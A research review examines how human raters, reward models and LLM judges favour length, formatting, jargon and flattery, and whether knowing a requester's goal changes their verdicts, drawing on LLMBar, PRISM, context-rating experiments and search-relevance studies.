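People strongly preferred lists, but they chose the shorter version about twice as often as the longer one and usually rejected jargon. The automated judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

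Across all five features, the models' choice differed from the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate was lowest for structure, at about 15% for the reward models, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. If the reward models had chosen jargon at random 47.5% of the time, they would have disagreed with people in about 49% of pairs. They therefore seem to have done no better than chance at predicting when people would find technical language appropriate.

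Some of the disagreement may be noise in the human verdicts. Only about 90 pairs per feature had a clear majority, so the human percentages have margins of error of up to 10 points. The reported agreement on length also implies that the three people gave the same verdict on only about one pair in six.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward models' training data. In 2,500 pairs from that data, when only one response had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models appear to have amplified these slight tendencies. On the altered pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people but +0.36 for reward models.

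The researchers then trained the reward models on extra examples in which the response with the added feature was labeled worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their scores on a general test barely changed. These features therefore sway reward models partly because of the training data, and developers can reduce the effect.

The human majority may not be the right standard for every feature. The researchers created the jargon by telling GPT-4o to write for "a technically proficient audience" and removed it by telling GPT-4o to write for non-experts, so the two versions suit different readers. The outside raters who judged them saw only the request. When they rejected jargon, they may have correctly guessed that most requesters were not specialists, or they may have chosen what they would rather read themselves.

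### Do people reward length in answers to their own requests?

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied raters who knew what the requester wanted because they had written the requests themselves. They analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 participants in PRISM. Each participant had first stated how much seven attributes, such as factuality, creativity and safety, mattered to them. The researchers measured which features of the text went with higher ratings, comparing only responses to the same message and adjusting for which model wrote them.

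Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had no question about it. Ratings were 5.56 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 100, for each standard deviation of extra length.

| Feature (one standard deviation more) | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the request | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence (no cut-off endings or repetition) | +1.58 |
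| Phrases urging caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

These effects are modest next to the differences between responses. The best and worst responses to the same message were typically 52 points apart. The model and the order of the responses explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings, and adding all twelve measured text features raised this to 25.6%. When participants later compared two responses from the same model, the association with length fell to 1.84 points.

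People's stated priorities barely predicted which text features they rewarded. For each attribute, Chen and colleagues chose a text feature as a stand-in, such as the number of figures and capitalised words for factuality. Participants who cared more about an attribute gave its stand-in only 0.09 points more weight on average (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). But the stand-ins were crude, since a false answer can be full of figures. When the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of how factual, creative or safe each model was, people did give higher ratings to models that were strong on the attributes they cared about.

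Participants may have based these impressions partly on length, since they thought longer responses were more factual and covered more viewpoints. Nobody checked the facts, so the study can't show whether longer responses were more accurate or only seemed so.

Some participants wanted longer responses. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments rewarded length less in other conversations, even when the comments came first. If preferences for length follow a bell curve with the spread the researchers estimated, about one participant in eleven would prefer shorter responses, other things being equal.

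In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by contrast, people usually chose the shorter response, probably because the two studies measured different kinds of length. In PRISM, longer responses often contained more information, and half of all responses were 57 words or shorter. Bharadwaj and colleagues added words without substance. People may well like longer answers because they expect more information, and dislike them when they notice it is missing. Their participants also had to explain each choice in writing, which may have made them read more closely.

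### Can judges prefer a plain right answer to a polished wrong one?

A rater who prefers a polished wrong answer to a plain right one has clearly made a mistake. Zeng, Yu and colleagues built LLMBar, an early test for this mistake, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). It has 419 pairs of responses in which one follows the request and the other doesn't.

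For 319 of the pairs in LLMBar, the researchers tried to make the wrong response more attractive. In the most common method, they took a request and found a similar one that asked for something different. A weaker model answered the original request, and a stronger writer answered the other. The stronger writer's answer served as the wrong response, since it read better but didn't do what the original request asked. The researchers then discarded most pairs that ChatGPT judged correctly and checked the rest by hand. Experts agreed with each other on 94% of LLMBar's pairs.

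GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5% of the ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the misleading ones. Judges based on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon did worse than chance on the misleading pairs. Zeng and colleagues selected pairs that had fooled ChatGPT, so these scores don't measure how often polish misleads judges in ordinary use. Adding rules to the prompt, such as putting faithful execution of the request first, raised GPT-4's accuracy on the misleading pairs to 80.8%. Having it also write its own criteria and a reference answer before judging raised its accuracy to 82.8%.

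Small judge models still make many errors on LLMBar. *VERA* (2026) reports a training method that raised accuracy on the misleading pairs from 59.6% to 65.0% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 57.1% to 70.2% for one with 14 billion. Both improved scores are below GPT-4's score from 2023.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated style from correctness more cleanly in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. They started with 2,092 questions that had known answers. GPT-4o expanded each right answer into a short explanation and wrote a wrong version with one planted error, such as an invented fact or reversed logic. The researchers then made a polished version of each pair, with a more formal and authoritative tone, and a padded version that roughly doubled the length of only the wrong answer.

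| Judge | Right on both plain and polished pairs | Right on both plain and padded pairs | Verdict changed after padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.7% | 92.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0% | 85.5% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 85.3% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 82.0% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 64.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 62.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.8% | 51.0% | 41.4% |

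Padding the wrong answer changed GPT-4o's verdict in a third of the pairs but Claude Sonnet 4.5's in only about 6%. Polishing had much less effect, though that test was probably easier because the rewriting seems to have covered both answers. All seven judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. The scores also depend on the source of the wrong answers, since every judge did worse when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them for a sample of 200 questions.

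Judges that resisted padding didn't always notice missing information. For one kind of planted error, GPT-4o deleted an essential condition from the answer, such as a medical reason to avoid a treatment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86% on these pairs, while the other judges scored between 92% and 95%. On a harder set, where the right answer had a small flaw and the wrong one had extra true statements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly only 36.7% of the time. That figure comes from only 30 pairs, but no judge scored above 57% on them. The coffee answer also omits an essential condition, blood pressure, and a rater couldn't tell that from its wording.

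RM-Bench tests reward models in a similar way. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), it compares right and wrong answers that differ in length and formatting. The right answer has the richer style in the easy comparisons, and the wrong answer does in the hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both, so the gap between a model's two scores measures how much style affects its ratings.

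### Why can't these studies show the effect of missing intent?

The effect of missing intent on polish is a difference between two quantities:

effect = preference for polish without the intent − preference for polish with the intent

None of these studies compares ratings made with and without knowledge of what the requester wanted. Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers who gave overall scores to imagine that they had sent the request themselves, but didn't tell them what a real requester wanted. Bharadwaj and colleagues also showed their raters only the request. Those raters chose jargon in 20.9% of pairs, but they might have chosen it far more often if they had known that a specialist was asking, and less often if they had known that a beginner was. The study therefore doesn't show how much of their preference came from guessing what the requester wanted.

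Chen and colleagues studied requesters, who knew their own intent, and found that they too gave longer responses higher ratings. Not knowing what the requester wanted therefore can't be the only reason length earns higher ratings. But no outside raters scored the same responses, and the study's 5.56 points on a scale can't be compared with a 33.7% choice rate from another study with different people, requests and responses.

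In LLMBar and the planted-error test, the question alone is usually enough to determine which answer is right. A judge should not need background about the requester to see that a padded answer with an invented fact is worse. These tests show that polish can mislead judges even when they have all the important information, so it would probably still sway ratings somewhat if every rater knew what the requester wanted.

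Knowing the intent could also change what counts as a mistake. A rater has good reason to mark down a list after learning that the requester will read the answer aloud, and to reward it after learning that the requester needs a checklist. An overall 90% preference for lists could therefore stay the same while individual verdicts changed in both directions. Not knowing the intent may also be part of why outside raters often disagree about verbosity and format. Raters who receive context give fewer surface-level reasons for their choices, which is some evidence that it changes how they judge.

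## What changes when raters are told the goal?

Researchers can measure how a missing goal affects ratings by giving the same responses to two groups of raters and telling only one group what the requester wanted. Few have tried this with people. In the largest experiment, by Malaviya and colleagues, outside raters who knew the goal agreed with each other slightly more and gave different reasons, but they mostly preferred the same models. In smaller experiments on film recommendations, raters who knew less about the requester tended to give higher marks.

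### An experiment with invented goals

Malaviya and colleagues used the 1,881 requests that three language models had all judged to need more context. Nobody had recorded what the original requesters wanted, so the researchers invented it. The models' follow-up questions each came with several possible answers, and GPT-4o picked one answer to each question so that together they described a consistent requester. For a five-day holiday in Switzerland, the questions covered the budget, preferred activities and travelling companions, so a rater might learn that the requester wanted a cheap trip to historical sites with family.

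The experiment had three settings:

- **No context:** the models answered the bare request, and the raters saw only the request and two responses.
- **Context for raters only:** the responses were the same, but the raters also saw the follow-up questions and answers.
- **Context for raters and models:** the models saw the context before answering, so the responses changed too.

Comparing the first two settings gives the cleanest test, because they differ only in what the raters are told. The third setting also measures how well each model uses what it knows about the requester.

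The researchers compared three pairs of models that ranked next to each other on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. For each pair of models and each setting, three people judged 100 pairs of responses, which gave 2,700 human ratings. The researchers randomly assigned people to settings and asked them to choose a response or call a tie, then explain why. Five automated judges also rated each pair of models, and no model judged its own responses.

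### Do raters agree more when they know the goal?

The study measures agreement as the share of verdicts that match the majority. A pair of responses scores 100% if all three people agree, 67% if two do and 33% if each gives a different verdict.

| Raters and models compared | No context | Context for raters only | Context for raters and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
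| People: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| People: Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Automated: GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| Automated: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| Automated: Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |

Human agreement rose in all six comparisons with the no-context setting, by 2.7 to 8.7 points. Only the largest gain was statistically significant, and in that setting the responses had changed too. When the responses were unchanged, agreement rose by 4.3, 5.3 and 2.7 points, but each comparison used 100 pairs of responses, too few for any of these gains to be firm evidence on its own.

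The percentages also make human agreement look higher than it was. Three people choosing at random between response A, response B and a tie would score 63% on this measure, because at least two of them would often agree by chance. Without context, people scored only 3 to 8 points above that.

The published percentages imply that all three raters agreed on 77 of the 300 pairs of responses when they had no context, and on 93 of the same pairs when they did. The number of pairs on which each rater gave a different verdict fell from 53 to 32. Context therefore seems to have helped the raters agree, but at least one still dissented on more than two-thirds of the pairs.

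Automated judges gained 7.8 to 10.6 points on unchanged responses, and all their gains were statistically significant. They rated far more pairs than people did, so smaller differences could reach significance. But their gains were also larger than people's, perhaps because they checked the context more systematically.

Malaviya and colleagues also report gains of 9 to 15 points for human raters when they count only pairs in which one response satisfied more of the context than the other. But the no-context figures they use there match the automated judges' figures to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. With the human no-context figures, the gains are about 11 to 13 points. Even these gains come from comparing a subset of pairs, which were probably easier to judge, with the full set.

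### Do raters choose different responses?

The table below covers the two settings with identical responses. Each cell gives the share of majority verdicts without context, then with it.

| Raters and models compared | First model won | Second model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40% → 41% | 49% → 51% | 11% → 9% |
| People: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 59% → 46% | 38% → 36% | 4% → 18% |
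| People: Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 39% → 37% | 54% → 50% | 7% → 13% |
| Automated: GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% → 54% | 53% → 46% | 8% → 0% |
| Automated: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 47% → 45% | 47% → 55% | 6% → 1% |
| Automated: Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 55% → 47% | 39% → 53% | 6% → 0% |

With context, the automated judges reversed their rankings of GPT-4o and Gemini and of Gemma and Jamba, and went from a near tie between Claude and Llama to favoring Llama. Human raters kept the same order in all three pairs, and how often they chose GPT-4o barely changed.

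Among human raters, the only large change was a 13-point fall in Claude's share, almost all of which went to ties. Each human percentage has a margin of error of up to 11 points, so the fall could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise in ties, from 3 of 80 majority verdicts to 15 of 85. Perhaps Claude's responses had an attractive style that mattered less once raters could see that both responses met the requester's needs equally well. But raters who have just ticked the same number of boxes for two responses may also call a tie only because the scores match.

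The context could have changed individual verdicts even though the totals stayed stable, because changes in opposite directions could cancel out. Such cancelling is likely here because the researchers invented a different requester for each request and had no reason to favour one model's usual style. A leaderboard might then rank models correctly on average even if many of its individual ratings were wrong for the person who asked.

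Human rankings did reverse when the models saw the context as well as the raters. GPT-4o then beat Gemini by 53% to 33%, and Gemma beat Jamba by 49% to 34%. A ranking based on bare requests can therefore fail to reflect how well models adapt to a requester. But because the raters were now judging different responses, the reversal doesn't show that not knowing the goal had misled them.

The researchers also tested which requesters GPT-4o's ordinary responses suited. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the relevance of each response from 1 to 5 for several kinds of requester, such as children, teenagers and older people. The responses scored highest for people with a basic understanding of the subject, young and middle-aged adults, people with middle or high incomes, and people from Western cultures.

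The researchers checked three of these patterns against human ratings of 75 requests. The correlation between the automated and human ratings was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, so the income finding is the least secure. If the patterns are right, raters who don't know who is asking may mainly overlook poor fits when the requester is older, poorer or not Western.

### Do raters pay less attention to style?

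Malaviya and colleagues report that context reduced the share of surface-level reasons by 5 to 7 percentage points. GPT-4o sorted the written explanations into surface-level reasons, such as clarity, conciseness, formatting, tone and length, and content-level reasons, such as relevance, correctness, completeness, level of detail and use of the context.

This is the closest the experiment comes to measuring whether raters favour polish when they don't know the goal, but it measures the reasons raters wrote down rather than what influenced their choices. Suppose a rater prefers a response about coffee for its neat headings. Without context, the rater writes that it is "clearer and better organised". With context, the same rater has just noted that the response covers blood pressure, and writes that it "mentions blood pressure and is well organised". GPT-4o might count the first reason as surface-level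 and the second as content-level, although the rater chose the response for its headings both times.

The categories make such a shift more likely, because only raters with context can praise a response for using it. People may also be poor at reporting what influences them, as Chen and colleagues' study suggested.

The count could also hide a real improvement. Some of the invented requesters wanted a short answer or a particular format. A rater who praises a response for being short because the requester asked for that is judging intent fulfilment, but GPT-4o could still classify the reason as surface-level because it concerns length.

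The automated judges' reasons are even harder to interpret. In the context settings, the judges were told to say which parts of the context the chosen response had handled better. Any judge that followed those instructions would likely give fewer surface-level reasons, regardless of why it chose that response.

A better test would compare the features of the responses that won. If missing context leads raters to favour polish, longer or more heavily formatted responses should win more often without context than with it. The data are public, so others could check this, although 300 pairs of unchanged responses may be too few to detect a small effect.

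### Did the information or the checklist make the difference?

Raters who saw the context had to mark whether each response satisfied each answer in it before giving an overall verdict. Raters without context gave their verdict without this step. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing the goal from the effect of working through a checklist.

A checklist can change ratings by itself, as Hosking and colleagues found when crowdworkers looked for errors before giving an overall score. A shared checklist could also raise agreement just by making all raters count the same things. The automated judges had a similar confound, because in the context settings they were instructed to choose the response that satisfied more of the context.

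The format of a rating task can affect which response a rater prefers. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, both by scoring each response separately and by choosing between the two. The same student gave the same preference in both tasks only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when choosing (59%).

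Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one of the tasks, and outright reversals made up about 12% of cases. The students didn't repeat either task in the same format, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. Even so, changing the task can plausibly shift ratings by more than adding context did when the responses stayed the same, which raised people's agreement by 3 to 5 points.

The effect of context may also have looked smaller than it is because everyone practised both versions of the task before starting. Unlike ordinary raters, those in the no-context group had therefore seen how follow-up questions can expose missing facts, and they may have begun to imagine such questions themselves.

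The invented goals could bias the result in either direction. People who checked a sample found about 90% of the sets of possible answers realistic, about 80% diverse and about 75% complete, but GPT-4o didn't pick answers according to how common they are among real requesters. If most people who ask about Switzerland want the mid-range trip that a rater would assume, the experiment would exaggerate the harm from not knowing the goal. However, the context listed about nine facts without ranking them by importance. A real requester may have one overriding need, such as a wheelchair-accessible route, and a rater who counts satisfied items could underweight that need.

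No requester was available to say whether raters judged better with context. Raters with context may have judged correctly for the invented person, but the person who typed the request might have disagreed.

### Are raters more generous when they know less?

*Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) used real conversations, so the needs withheld from raters were ones a person had expressed. The 40 conversations came from ReDial, a dataset in which one person asks another for film recommendations. Crowdworkers judged one response from each conversation after reading none, some or all of the earlier messages. Other groups read a short description of what the requester wanted instead of the earlier messages.

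The crowdworkers judged relevance and usefulness in separate tasks. A recommendation was relevant if the film matched the requester's preferences, such as genre or actor, and raters could answer only yes or no. For usefulness, they used a three-point scale and also saw the requester's next message. A requester who had already watched the recommended film might therefore have received a relevant but useless response.

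| What raters saw besides the current exchange | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The requester's first statement of what they wanted | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's description of what they wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Raters judged more responses to be relevant and more to be useful when they saw no earlier messages than when they saw three or seven. Siro and colleagues think raters gave responses the benefit of the doubt because they had no evidence against them. If someone asks for "another one like that" and the rater can't see which film they mean, almost any recommendation could be right.

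This is consistent with the leniency that one of the rival accounts predicts, but there is another possible explanation. Suppose a rater thinks each of ten films has a 60% chance of suiting the requester. If the rater can answer only yes or no and wants to be right as often as possible, they will mark all ten as relevant, even though only about six are. Withholding the goal could therefore raise the ratings without making raters more generous.

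Raters agreed more about relevance when they saw more of the conversation. The majority verdict with no earlier messages shown matched the verdict with seven shown for about 61% of responses, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Agreement about usefulness peaked at three messages and then fell. With all seven, raters sometimes had to weigh conflicting evidence, such as when a response repeated an earlier recommendation but the requester then said they would watch it.

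Usefulness verdicts changed far more than relevance verdicts. The majority usefulness verdict from raters who saw no earlier messages matched the verdict from those who saw seven for only about 15% of responses. Random ratings spread evenly over a three-point scale would match about a third of the time. The lower rate suggests that the extra messages systematically shifted the ratings, though the sample was small.

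The form of the context also mattered. Agreement was highest when raters saw the requester's own first statement of what they wanted. The researchers found these statements by searching for phrases such as "looking for". Raters given this statement judged 60% of responses not useful, compared with 47.5% for those given GPT-4's description and 45% for those given its summary. With 40 conversations, the gap between 60% and 45% is six responses. Still, the result suggests that a sentence in the requester's own words can raise agreement as much as a full conversation, and that a paraphrase may lose useful information.

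Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the people who had asked for the films, so they couldn't tell which condition gave the most accurate verdicts. They also had raters judge one response at a time, so the study can't show whether leniency would affect comparisons.

### What does the requester's reaction add?

A second study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024), varied whether raters saw the requester's next message, which often reveals a part of the intent that the first request left out. In one example, someone asks for a light but thought-provoking film similar to *Inception* or *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and gets *The Matrix*. Their next message explains that they wanted films by Christopher Nolan, who directed *Inception*.

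The researchers randomly assigned crowdworkers to see the next message or not. Three people in each group rated each of 100 responses on scales from 0 to 100.

| Quality | Median without next message | Median with it | Kappa without | Kappa with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 71 | 65 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Usefulness | 70 | 56 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Interestingness | 37 | 50 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Explanation quality | 25 | 22 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

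Usefulness ratings fell by 14 points once raters saw the requester's reaction in the next message. A forced yes-or-no choice can't explain the drop, because raters who were unsure could have given a middling score. Without the next message, the median scores for relevance and usefulness were almost identical, so raters asked whether a response was useful to a particular person seem to have judged whether it was on topic. This fits attribute substitution, because relevance is easier to judge than usefulness. It also fits the averaging account, since relevance may have been the best evidence of usefulness they had.

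Interestingness scores rose by 13 points when raters were told the goal, so not knowing it didn't make raters more generous about every quality. Interestingness covered how engaging the response was, including its language, and was the study's closest measure of surface polish. But this result doesn't show how much weight polish would have had in an overall verdict, which is what the theory concerns.

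The raters also agreed less about three of the four qualities when they knew more. But their usefulness ratings correlated more strongly with two experts' judgements of satisfaction, rising from 0.55 to 0.66. For relevance, the correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.51. Developers choosing between the two methods by agreement alone would have picked the one whose usefulness ratings matched the experts' judgements less closely. However, the experts hadn't requested the films, so their judgement is only a substitute for the requesters'.

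The requester's next message shows raters the goal, but it often also includes the requester's verdict on the recommendation. Some raters gave high scores to irrelevant recommendations because the requester had accepted them, while others marked down relevant ones because the requester disliked the film. The fall in usefulness therefore combines the effects of learning what the requester wanted and whether they were pleased.

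An earlier experiment found a similar pattern in other kinds of conversation. In *Beyond Turing*, Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019) took 30 exchanges from each of four datasets, covering bus information, restaurant searches and everyday talk. Four of the researchers scored each response from 1 to 5, with and without the next message. Scores were higher without it in 35.0% of cases, lower in 18.6% and the same in 46.3%. With the next message shown, the raters agreed more in all four datasets. For one set of bus enquiries, kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.62.

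The raters had designed that study themselves and expected the next message to help, which may have influenced their scores. They also had to guess what some messages meant. In one conversation, a speaker asks how hard a climb will be, hears that it is very difficult, and then asks what the other person did last week. The raters took the change of subject as a sign of dissatisfaction and lowered the score from 5 to 3, but the speaker may have moved on because they had the answer they needed.

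Despite these weaknesses, the results are evidence against simple leniency, because nearly one score in five was too low without the next message. If raters just gave every response the benefit of the doubt, learning more should rarely raise a score, whereas averaging predicts changes in both directions.

Automated judges can make similar mistakes. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) found that one judge's safety scores for advice to highly vulnerable users fell from 5 to 3 out of 7 when it was given their profiles. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that, without the user's complaint, a judge preferred the response that fixed it in only 34% to 54% of cases from real conversations.

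### Has anyone varied the goal and the polish together?

A limited search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that directly measured whether knowing the goal makes human raters less susceptible to polish. Such an experiment would have to vary both what raters know about the goal and how polished the responses are. Two studies from 2026 each cover part of the question.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) varied the length of responses to legal tasks, but not what raters knew about the goal. Raters first compared responses of different quality. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers rewrote the lower-quality response to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimate that length accounted for about 66% of the raters' original above-chance preference for the better response. They don't treat all of this as bias, because a good legal answer may need extra length to cover exceptions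 and fine distinctions. A rater who knew whether the requester wanted a quick summary or a full analysis could better judge whether the length was useful.

In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six people compared responses to coding requests after reading a description of the intended user. They were told to ignore correctness and choose the response that served this user better. They rated tone, clarity and mental effort separately from how well each response suited the user's way of working, so the study distinguished some kinds of polish from fit. But every rater saw the description, so there was no uninformed group for comparison.

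## Do people who asked the question judge answers differently from people who did not?

In the experiments with invented goals, no requester was present to say whether informed raters judged better. Other researchers have had requesters and outside raters judge the same results. Outside raters usually agree with requesters about which system is better when the systems differ greatly in quality, but they often misjudge whether a particular answer satisfied the person who asked. Researchers have studied this longest in web search, where raters routinely judge results for strangers' queries.

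### What happens when searchers judge their own queries?

A company that samples a query from its search logs usually can't ask the person who typed it, although Microsoft has collected some labels from real searchers on Bing. In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) instead got their queries from the raters themselves. Over 19 weeks, they invited a large pool of paid US raters to look through their Google histories and contribute queries they had typed for personal reasons, and collected 23,530 queries.

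In each of six experiments, raters saw a query with two lists of ten results side by side. They chose the list they would prefer if they had typed the query, or said they had no preference. Each query went to its requester and to five other raters picked at random. Nobody told the raters which queries were their own, so they could recognise them only from memory. The same people were requesters for some queries and outside raters for others, so it is unlikely that one group was more skilled or careful.

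In five of the experiments, the researchers made one list worse than the other, assuming that Google's own ranking is better on average than any reshuffled version. They scored each choice as +1 for the better list, 0 for no preference and −1 for the worse list. The table shows how many ratings each group would need to establish which list was better.

| How the worse list differed | Requesters | Outside raters | Saving | Was the gap in mean scores significant? |
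|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results 42–50 replaced results 12–20 | 19 | 24 | 21% | Yes |
| Two high results swapped places with two lower ones | 191 | 322 | 41% | Yes |
| Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 | 0% | No |
| Result 21 moved up to fifth place in an already weak list | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% | No |
| Results came from the query with its third word removed | 24 | 43 | 44% | Yes |

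Requesters had higher mean scores than outside raters in all five experiments, by 0.003 to 0.049. Even the largest gap is small, equivalent to about one rater in 40 switching from the worse list to the better one. But when the mean is also small, a small gap can greatly reduce the number of ratings needed. That number is about (1.96 × s / m)², where m is the mean score and s is the standard deviation. If outside raters average 0.10 and requesters average 0.13 with the same standard deviation, requesters need 41% fewer ratings.

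The requesters' advantage depended on how the lists were produced. When the lists came from far down Google's ranking, requesters chose the worse list about as often as outside raters did, but they said "no preference" less often. When the researchers had removed a word from the query, requesters chose the worse list less often than outside raters did. For example, the researchers removed "Mastercard" from the query "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty". An outside rater has to guess whether that word mattered, which the person who typed the query already knows.

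The sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Outside raters had disliked the change in earlier tests, but data from live traffic had been much closer to neutral. In this experiment, outside raters disliked it too, while requesters were roughly neutral, and the difference was statistically significant. In the other experiments, outside raters had shared the requesters' preference, but less strongly. Here, their ratings might have led Google to reject a change that searchers didn't mind. However, the change had attracted attention because its earlier results conflicted. Chouldechova and Mease also published neither its details nor the traffic data, so nobody else can check the comparison.

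The accuracy measure may understate the requesters' advantage. If a requester had an unusual need and preferred the list that was worse on average, the experiment counted that choice as a mistake. Some raters also judged results for their own queries months after typing them and may have forgotten what they wanted.

Requesters had already seen Google's results for their queries, so memory could also have exaggerated their advantage. The two largest savings came from experiments where the better list was Google's original top ten. But a third experiment with that list showed no saving, and requesters did significantly better in the first experiment, where both lists matched the original only in the top position.

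### Does the advantage come from expertise or from having the need?

People often search for things they already know something about, so requesters may judge well because they understand the subject, not because they know their own purpose. *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* (Kinney, Huffman and Zhai, 2008) studied expertise on its own by comparing generalist raters with experts on computer-programming and biomedical queries. The generalists gave shallower and less accurate ratings and disagreed significantly more often about what the queries meant. They often appeared to "give up" and rely on surface features, such as whether a page contained the words in the query.

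This is some of the most direct evidence that raters turn to surface features when they don't understand a request. It fits attribute substitution, since anyone can check for matching words. But matching words differ from polish, and the experts were outside raters too. They had a better idea of what such queries usually mean, but they didn't know what a particular searcher wanted.

Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, separated the two advantages by comparing three groups of raters:

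- **Gold:** experts who had devised the search topics themselves.
- **Silver:** experts who had not devised the topics.
- **Bronze:** people who had neither devised the topics nor had the expertise.

Agreement was low between all three groups. According to Chouldechova and Mease, the topics' creators agreed more with the other experts than with the non-experts, so expertise seems to reduce the disagreement but not eliminate it. The study had no non-experts judging their own searches, which is the position of many people who ask a chatbot about their health. They know why they are asking, but they may not be able to tell whether the answer is correct.

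Expertise doesn't always help, either. *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics* (Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier study of legal searches in which people without legal training judged documents better than legal experts did.

Wakeling and colleagues also tested outside raters who could read the requester's purpose. They collected 40 real search tasks from 20 people at a university. Each person wrote down what they were looking for, why they wanted it and what would make a page relevant. For example, one wanted to know what led to the 2008 recession and explained that pages only about the recession period would not help. The requesters then judged web pages for their own tasks, and for some tasks five other participants judged the same pages after reading the requester's description.

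Agreement between requesters and outside raters was high, even though the outside raters knew less about the topics, found them less interesting and took longer. This suggests that a few sentences describing the purpose can replace much of what the requester knows. But every outside rater saw this description, so the study can't show how much it helped. Wakeling and colleagues cite mixed evidence from other studies. One suggests that short descriptions lead outside raters to accept more documents as relevant. In another, more detailed descriptions didn't make raters more reliable.

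### How can rankings stay stable when raters disagree?

The best-known evidence that outside raters are good enough comes from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine tests run by the US standards agency NIST. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) examined whether TREC's results depended on who judged the documents. For each of 49 search topics, the topic's writer judged the documents first, and then two other assessors rejudged a sample of them. By NIST's count, 14 assessors took part in all.

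A topic's author and other assessors often disagreed about which documents were relevant. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) measures their overlap as the number of documents that both marked relevant, divided by the number that at least one of them did. The overlap was 42% for one set of assessors and 49% for the other. Because the sample contained an unusually large share of documents that the author had marked relevant, the paper estimates that the figures would have been only 30% and 35% for the full set of documents.

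Yet the rankings of search systems barely changed. Their average correlation was 0.938 on Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. This means about 97% of pairs stayed in the same order. Soboroff and colleagues also found only small differences between the rankings from their three groups. But the differences were consistent, and the researchers still preferred the judgements of the people who had devised the topics.

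TREC topics normally included a written description of what the searcher wanted, so these results don't show that outside raters can judge answers without that context. The assessors who wrote the topics were also writing them for a test, so they didn't necessarily need the information themselves.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the exercise with short queries and no descriptions. They used 43 queries from Bing's logs that had been part of a 2019 TREC test. Eight search researchers re-judged many of the documents, with two assigned to each query. Neither they nor the original assessors had typed the queries, so the study compares outside raters with each other.

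Kappa between the original and new judgements was only 0.11 to 0.19 on a four-point scale, and about 0.3 when the researchers reduced the scale to relevant or not relevant. The annotators' notes on what they thought each searcher wanted help to explain the disagreement. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one annotator imagined someone who wanted to know how the condition would affect a sibling. The other imagined a medical reader who already knew the definitions and only needed to know specifically how the two conditions are connected. Under the second reading, almost none of the documents were relevant.

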